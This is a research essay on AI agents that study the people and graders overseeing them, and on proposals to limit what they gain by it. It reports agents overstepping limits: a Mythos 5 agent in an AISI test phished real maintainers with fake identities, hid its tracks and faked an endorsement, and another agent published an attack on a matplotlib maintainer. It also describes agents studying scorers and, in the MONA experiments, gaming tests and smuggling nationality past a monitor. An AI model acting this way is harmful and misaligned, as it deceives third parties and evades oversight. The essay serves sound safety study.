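Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited quotations of the agents' original reasoning to 30 passages. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that in some judgement calls while drafting, they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

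A more serious limit is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

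This matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. A reviewer that takes an agent's side may miss signs of deception, so the lack of strong examples is weaker evidence than the many clear cases of agents discussing the scorer.

### An agent that researched software maintainers

The second incident that July involved people more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

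In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words related to the challenge and found an open-source project that it wrongly took to be part of the challenge. It decided to get malicious code into the project. Like the agent seeking a permit, it needed someone else's approval, in this case from one of the project's maintainers.

AISI confirms that the agent researched the project's human maintainers. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that it looked at their public profiles. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a follow-up study by AISI researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes an edited copy of the agent's working notes. The notes covered the maintainers' recent activity, whether they invited contributions, which AI coding tools they used, and whether they had answered an earlier report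 from an outsider. Collecting this information was surveillance in the sense used here.

There is no sign that the agent gave up much for this information. The profiles were public, and looking at them did not put its task at risk. It lost more by spending time on a project unrelated to the challenge. A timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), covers more than 34 hours.

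What the agent learned about people did affect its next steps. Its notes included a fallback plan in case its first approach got no response, and it created fake identities to pressure a maintainer. When another user publicly warned that its code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, then had a second fake account vouch for the code. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own reply so that it would look independent. This involved modelling how people would interpret the timing. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

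AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. But it had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told them to avoid social engineering. Willison was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour but do not fully explain it, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

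### Evidence that the agent ignored

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainers as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the model from its notes, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the challenge. A simulator produced the results of the model's actions, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

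With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

One possible explanation is that the model gave no weight to harming a stranger, in which case learning that the maintainer was real would be worth nothing to it. However, one of the additions was that the attack would not lead to the protected data, and even an agent that cared only about the task should have changed its plan on learning that.

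Mythos 5 therefore researched people to make its plan work but disregarded evidence that the plan could not work. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The longer it pursued the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, even though the new evidence mostly suggested that the maintainer was real.

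Investigating the question did not correct the error. When the researchers told several models to find out whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the others often concluded the maintainer was real. The investigation itself took place in a simulation, which weakens the comparison because it is unclear what a careful investigator should have concluded. Still, Mythos 5 did not behave like the ideal agent in Good's theorem, and more information about people may not make a model like this more careful with them.

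### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source Python library for drawing graphs, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent then looked into his past contributions and published a post attacking him.

Shambaugh was the agent's overseer. The agent studied him only after he refused its code, and it found material for the attack. It used public records, so it gave up little to get them. If it hoped to shame him into changing his mind, the research was a means to its original goal, but the post could also have been retaliation. The behaviour would look similar either way. The code stayed rejected.

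The operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reviewing the post before it appeared, though the operator had an obvious interest in denying responsibility. The agent's standing instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, so the attack may owe as much to the combative character the operator had given it as to its goal of getting code accepted.

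### From incidents to frequencies

These cases show that agents sometimes investigate people and graders without being told to, but they don't show how often. People noticed these cases because something went wrong. An agent that looked up a reviewer and then did its work properly would probably go unnoticed.

Even the figures that look like rates don't measure how often agents investigated people or their graders. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are those in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, whether or not it researched anyone. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board came from a pool of tens of thousands, but the investigators selected transcripts by searching for use of the board, so they could not tell how many of the other agents had also tried to study the scorer. According to The Record, AISI has begun to search about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour,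 which could give a better idea of how common it is in AISI's own tests.

None of the three cases has a control group either. In a controlled experiment based on the Hugging Face incident, researchers would give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones. They would tell half of each group exactly how the scorer works and check whether those agents study it less than the others.

Järviniemi and colleagues provide the closest thing to a measured frequency. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how far the models went against outsiders. All eight frequently investigated an outside party, such as the maintainer of an open-source project, but they differed greatly in how often they tried to deliver malicious code to one:

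| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
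| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Investigating an outsider was therefore a poor predictor of whether a model would attack one. An overseer that treated every such investigation as a sign of an attack would raise many false alarms, at least with the models near the bottom of the table.

Some of the low figures are less reassuring than others. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might try where an attack is easier. The newer Anthropic models usually objected on principle, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test, and might behave differently if they didn't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

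The scenarios were also far from typical work. Every run started with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, so even the agents that only investigated outsiders had already had trouble with the permitted methods.

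## Proposals to limit what an agent gains by studying people

Someone who wants an agent to study people less can keep facts from it or make those facts less useful to it. An agent that is only denied a valuable fact still has a reason to look for it and may do so, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Building systems without models of people

The most thorough way to withhold knowledge is to build an AI system that never learns much about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for research on such systems in "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019). They use "human model" to mean any model of human preferences, thinking or behaviour, such as a predictor of whether people would approve of an outcome.

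Their main argument is that an AI system's knowledge of people can make audits less reliable. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and people check the design before anyone builds it. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the system knows nothing about them, but it may only look good if the system has learned what people approve of. Similarly, a high exam mark is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past papers instead of the subject.

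As an invented example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system learns enough about the auditors to get 80% of its bad designs approved, only about 53% of approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a programming mistake could have worse results. They concede that withholding human models does not solve the whole problem, because engineers who repeatedly reject and revise flawed designs may gradually select for versions that fool them. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure within a system that models its auditors.

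AI systems that don't model people would be less useful. People often teach AI systems what to do through approval, examples or corrections. Without models of people, someone would have to state each task in terms that do not depend on people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that this is hard, since a transit network exists to serve people and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

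Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the question with Garrabrant, objected that the approach also gives up human guidance of how a system thinks. A system under such guidance will probably learn about its overseers to satisfy them, but could also be much safer. Garrabrant argued that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks, and that researchers had neglected avoiding human models. Shah thought that safe AI with very little human modelling was a much less likely prospect, though he favoured steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

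### Hiding particular facts

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered a related idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). A model being trained to answer questions can score well by answering honestly or by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give different answers when the person is wrong. If the model knew too little about people to predict them, training might teach it to answer honestly.

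Christiano doubted that this would work. Anything people make reveals something about how they think, and training on people's answers would itself let the AI infer how they see the world. Safety would also depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He therefore preferred methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people and of its own training.

It is also hard to check that a model has not learned about people. One idea in the discussion under his post is to have a second model try to extract such knowledge from the first, and to train the first until the second fails. But if the second model already knows about people, nobody can tell whether a fact it produces came from the first model or from its own knowledge.

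The broad version of the proposal comes too late for language models pretrained on human text. Designers can still withhold particular facts, such as who will review a piece of work or what a grader checks. They can also delay some decisions so that the agent has nothing to learn about them yet, for instance by choosing inspections only after it submits its work. Christiano similarly had more hope for making training too complex to reason about, by adding more AI systems to it, than for hiding how it works. He compared adding this complexity to hiding a secret key, and hiding how training works to hiding the details of a protocol.

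### Objectives that ignore changes in a person

A designer can also change the agent's objective without limiting what it knows. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate states, which are parts of the world that an agent could easily harm on purpose and for which it is hard to write a good reward. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers of a recommender may not want to decide which beliefs it should encourage, but they can remove its incentive to change them.

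An ordinary agent counts everything that follows from an action a, including any benefit from changing the delicate state Z. A path-specific objective evaluates the action as if Z had developed the way it would have after some default action d:

ordinary objective = E[ U(a, Z(a)) ]

path-specific objective = E[ U(a, Z(d)) ]

The recommender that earned its reward from predicted clicks, discussed earlier, is a special case in which Z stays at its starting value.

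In the first test, a simulated agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route brings a reward of 1 and the short route brings 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay there whatever it does, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. The agent therefore still gains from knowing where the person is, even though the new objective removes its reason to move them.

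The second test simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences less than the ordinary version did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it.

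The designer also has to estimate how the person's state would have developed by default, which requires observing at least part of that state. Preventing an agent from influencing people's beliefs could therefore require collecting more information about those beliefs.

World-influencing goals raise a more basic difficulty. The permit agent succeeds by changing the official's view of an application. If the designer treats that view as delicate, the agent calculates the same payoff for every pitch, so knowing the official's type is worth nothing, but the agent also has no reason to write a good pitch. If the designer protects only the official's general priorities, the agent can do its job, and knowing the type is still worth 25.

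### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent usually gathers information as part of a longer plan, learning something now to use later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that gives an agent no incentive to learn such plans unless its overseer can see their merit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards that come later. MONA credits it only with

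immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be, made without seeing its results. Suppose the permit agent looks up the official in one step and applies for the permit in the next. Ordinary training would reward the search if a permit followed. With MONA, the reward for the search depends only on the overseer's approval, so an overseer who finds the search intrusive can give it no reward.

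Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks that allowed an agent to cheat over several steps. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward and wrote better code.

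Another task involved getting information past an overseer. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not penalise this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its score barely changed when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

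In the third task, a simple simulated agent could collect a reward twice by pushing a box in front of a camera. It learned to do this when its training accounted for outcomes many steps ahead, but not when its training accounted for only one step ahead.

MONA prevents an agent from learning good strategies whose value its overseer cannot foresee. Writing in January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for existing systems, because they considered the risks too limited to justify this loss.

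A more serious objection is that MONA leaves the agent a good reason to study whoever approves its steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they note that it can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. An agent that knows the rater's blind spots may be able to do this in a single step. MONA also does not prevent other one-step problems, such as sycophancy. A model may still carry out longer schemes for reasons unrelated to this training.

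The approval must also not depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed model made after reading the rewritten application. The model in training again learned to convey nationality, this time to the fixed model.

### Charging for information

A designer could leave the agent's goal as it is and subtract a penalty for each search. In the permit example, the signal that is right 80% of the time is worth 13, so a penalty of 15 would deter the agent from seeking it. But the penalty stops working if the permit is worth more than about 115 instead of 100. If the permit is worth 1,000, the same signal is worth 130. Repeated use can also make the penalty too small, since learning an official's type once could be worth as much as 165 over a long series of applications.

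The charge could rise with the stakes. If it were 15% of the permit's value, the agent would never acquire this signal for a single application. It would still choose to learn the official's type with certainty, since that knowledge is worth 25% of the permit's value. A charge high enough to prevent that could also deter the agent from asking the client useful questions, unless the designer sets separate charges for different kinds of information.

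Economists often recommend setting a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. If a search does 15 worth of harm to the official, the agent should search only when the gain exceeds 15. On this view, it is acceptable for the agent to accept a charge of 15 for a signal worth 130. However, the client gets the benefit and the official bears the harm, perhaps without having agreed to it. People who regard privacy as a right will want a limit that holds however large the gain is.

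One possible limit is to allow the agent one search per application. This would restrict how often the agent searches, but not how intrusive each search is. The agent would also use each search to learn whichever fact was worth most to it, such as the priorities of a minister whom 40 officials follow.

### Whether agents take only the data they need

Data minimisation is the principle, found in European privacy law, that organisations should collect and use only the personal data they need for a given purpose. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents follow it.

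*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and the software platform GitLab. For each task, the agent received private messages or notes that contained the information it needed along with irrelevant sensitive details. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change using a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence, and the agent mentioned the absence in its public comment.

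Agents running on six models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic revealed irrelevant details in 10–46% of tasks. Instructions that explained data minimisation and gave worked examples reduced this to 6–18%, but task completion also fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because the agents refused harmless requests.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also report that models protect privacy less well when they act than their answers about whether to share a detail suggest. The comparison seems to contain an error, because its figures for the agents' privacy match the paper's figures for task completion. Compared with the privacy scores in the main results, the models' answers greatly overstate privacy for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are about right for GPT-4-turbo and understate privacy for both Llama models.

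AgentDAM gives agents the data, so it measures what they disclose but not what they collect. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested collection directly in *PrivacyPeek*, using 1,182 cases that an agent could complete without collecting unnecessary sensitive data. In one case, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's entire record, which included a national identity number and home address.

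All ten models sometimes collected sensitive data they did not need, in 7–52% of cases. Models that completed more tasks generally collected more, though GPT-5.1 was an exception. The researchers gave five of the models an instruction to avoid unneeded sensitive data:

| Model | Tasks completed without the instruction | Cases with unneeded data, without the instruction | Cases with unneeded data, with the instruction |
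|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |

These results are not clear evidence that the agents valued the extra data, because an agent has no reason to leave a useless fact that is free to take. A very small charge should stop a rational agent from collecting such data without deterring it from buying valuable information. Some of the extra data may have had a little value, because Zhang and colleagues also counted data as unneeded if it would only have confirmed an answer or added context. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

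Models may also misjudge what they need. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for the smallest amount of personal detail a model needs to answer a prompt as well as it would with the full text. Larger models needed less than smaller ones, and GPT-5 could answer as well with 85.7% of the personal detail redacted. This fits the idea that general competence makes personal facts less valuable. But when models had to predict how much detail they needed, they kept too much.

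A company can restrict what an agent can open rather than rely on the agent's judgement. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design called AirGapAgent, in which a filter passes on only the user data a task requires. But nobody may know at the start exactly what the task will require, and asking the user to approve every addition is a burden.

Rules about which sources an agent may use are weaker than technical barriers. *GapLeak* (2026) found that when permitted data left a gap, agents turned to more sensitive sources that they could reach but weren't permitted to use. Office agents similarly took more shortcuts when the official route no longer worked. A rule that withholds a necessary fact can therefore lead an agent to collect more sensitive data than it otherwise would. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a process, rather than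 the agent, set the limits, build them into the tools and send unclear cases to a human reviewer.

### Asking instead of watching

The permit agent could search the official's private records, or it could ask the official what they care about. If it asks, the official knows the agent is interested and can refuse to answer.

Asking the official also makes a covert search less valuable. Suppose the records identify the official's type 90% of the time. With no other information, a search raises the agent's expected payoff from 65 to 84, a gain of 19. If the official has already given an answer that is right 80% of the time, the agent's expected payoff is 78 without a search. The search then adds only 6, assuming errors in the two sources are unrelated, and it would add nothing if the answer were completely reliable.

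People have less reason to answer reliably when the agent might use the answer against them. An official who expects the agent to use the answer to push through a weak application may prefer to mislead it, unlike the person in an assistance game. If half of all such answers are false, asking is worthless and the search is worth 19 again. An agent is therefore most likely to ask openly instead of collecting information covertly when the person also benefits from what it learns.

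Penalizing an agent for taking up a person's time can discourage it from asking openly. If the agent subtracts 8 for the time the official spends answering, a question that is right 80% of the time has a net value of 5, while a search of the records, with nothing subtracted, has a value of 19. An agent that could choose only one would search the records. To make it prefer the question, its objective would have to subtract more than 14 from the value of the search for the official's loss of privacy.

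Openness has a further advantage when the person is an overseer, because the overseer can explain the standards for good work but decline to say which pieces will be inspected.

### What the proposals change

The proposals differ in whether they lower the value of information or only make it harder to get, and in how much they take away from an agent that is trying to help:

| Proposal | Effect on the value of facts about people | What a helpful agent may lose |
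|---|---|---|
| No human models | None, since it only blocks access | Knowledge of what people want |
| Hiding facts about oversight | None, since it only blocks access | Help in judging how far to trust feedback |
| Inspections chosen after submission | Removes the value of predicting individual inspections | The chance to focus its own checks on uninspected work |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the value of facts useful only for changing a protected state | Influence that the task may require |
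| MONA | Removes the trained incentive to collect facts for later steps, unless the overseer approves | Good plans the overseer cannot foresee |
| Charge for each search | Lowers the net value by a fixed amount | Useful facts worth less than the charge |
| Restricted data access | None, since it only blocks access | Data that nobody expected the task to need |
| Open questions | Lowers the additional value of covert collection | Little, if answers are reliable and take little effort |

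Blocking access does the least harm when the facts are useful mainly for evading a check. An overseer can therefore withhold the list of inspections with little harm to honest work, but withholding a reviewer's standards could also hinder an agent trying to do good work.
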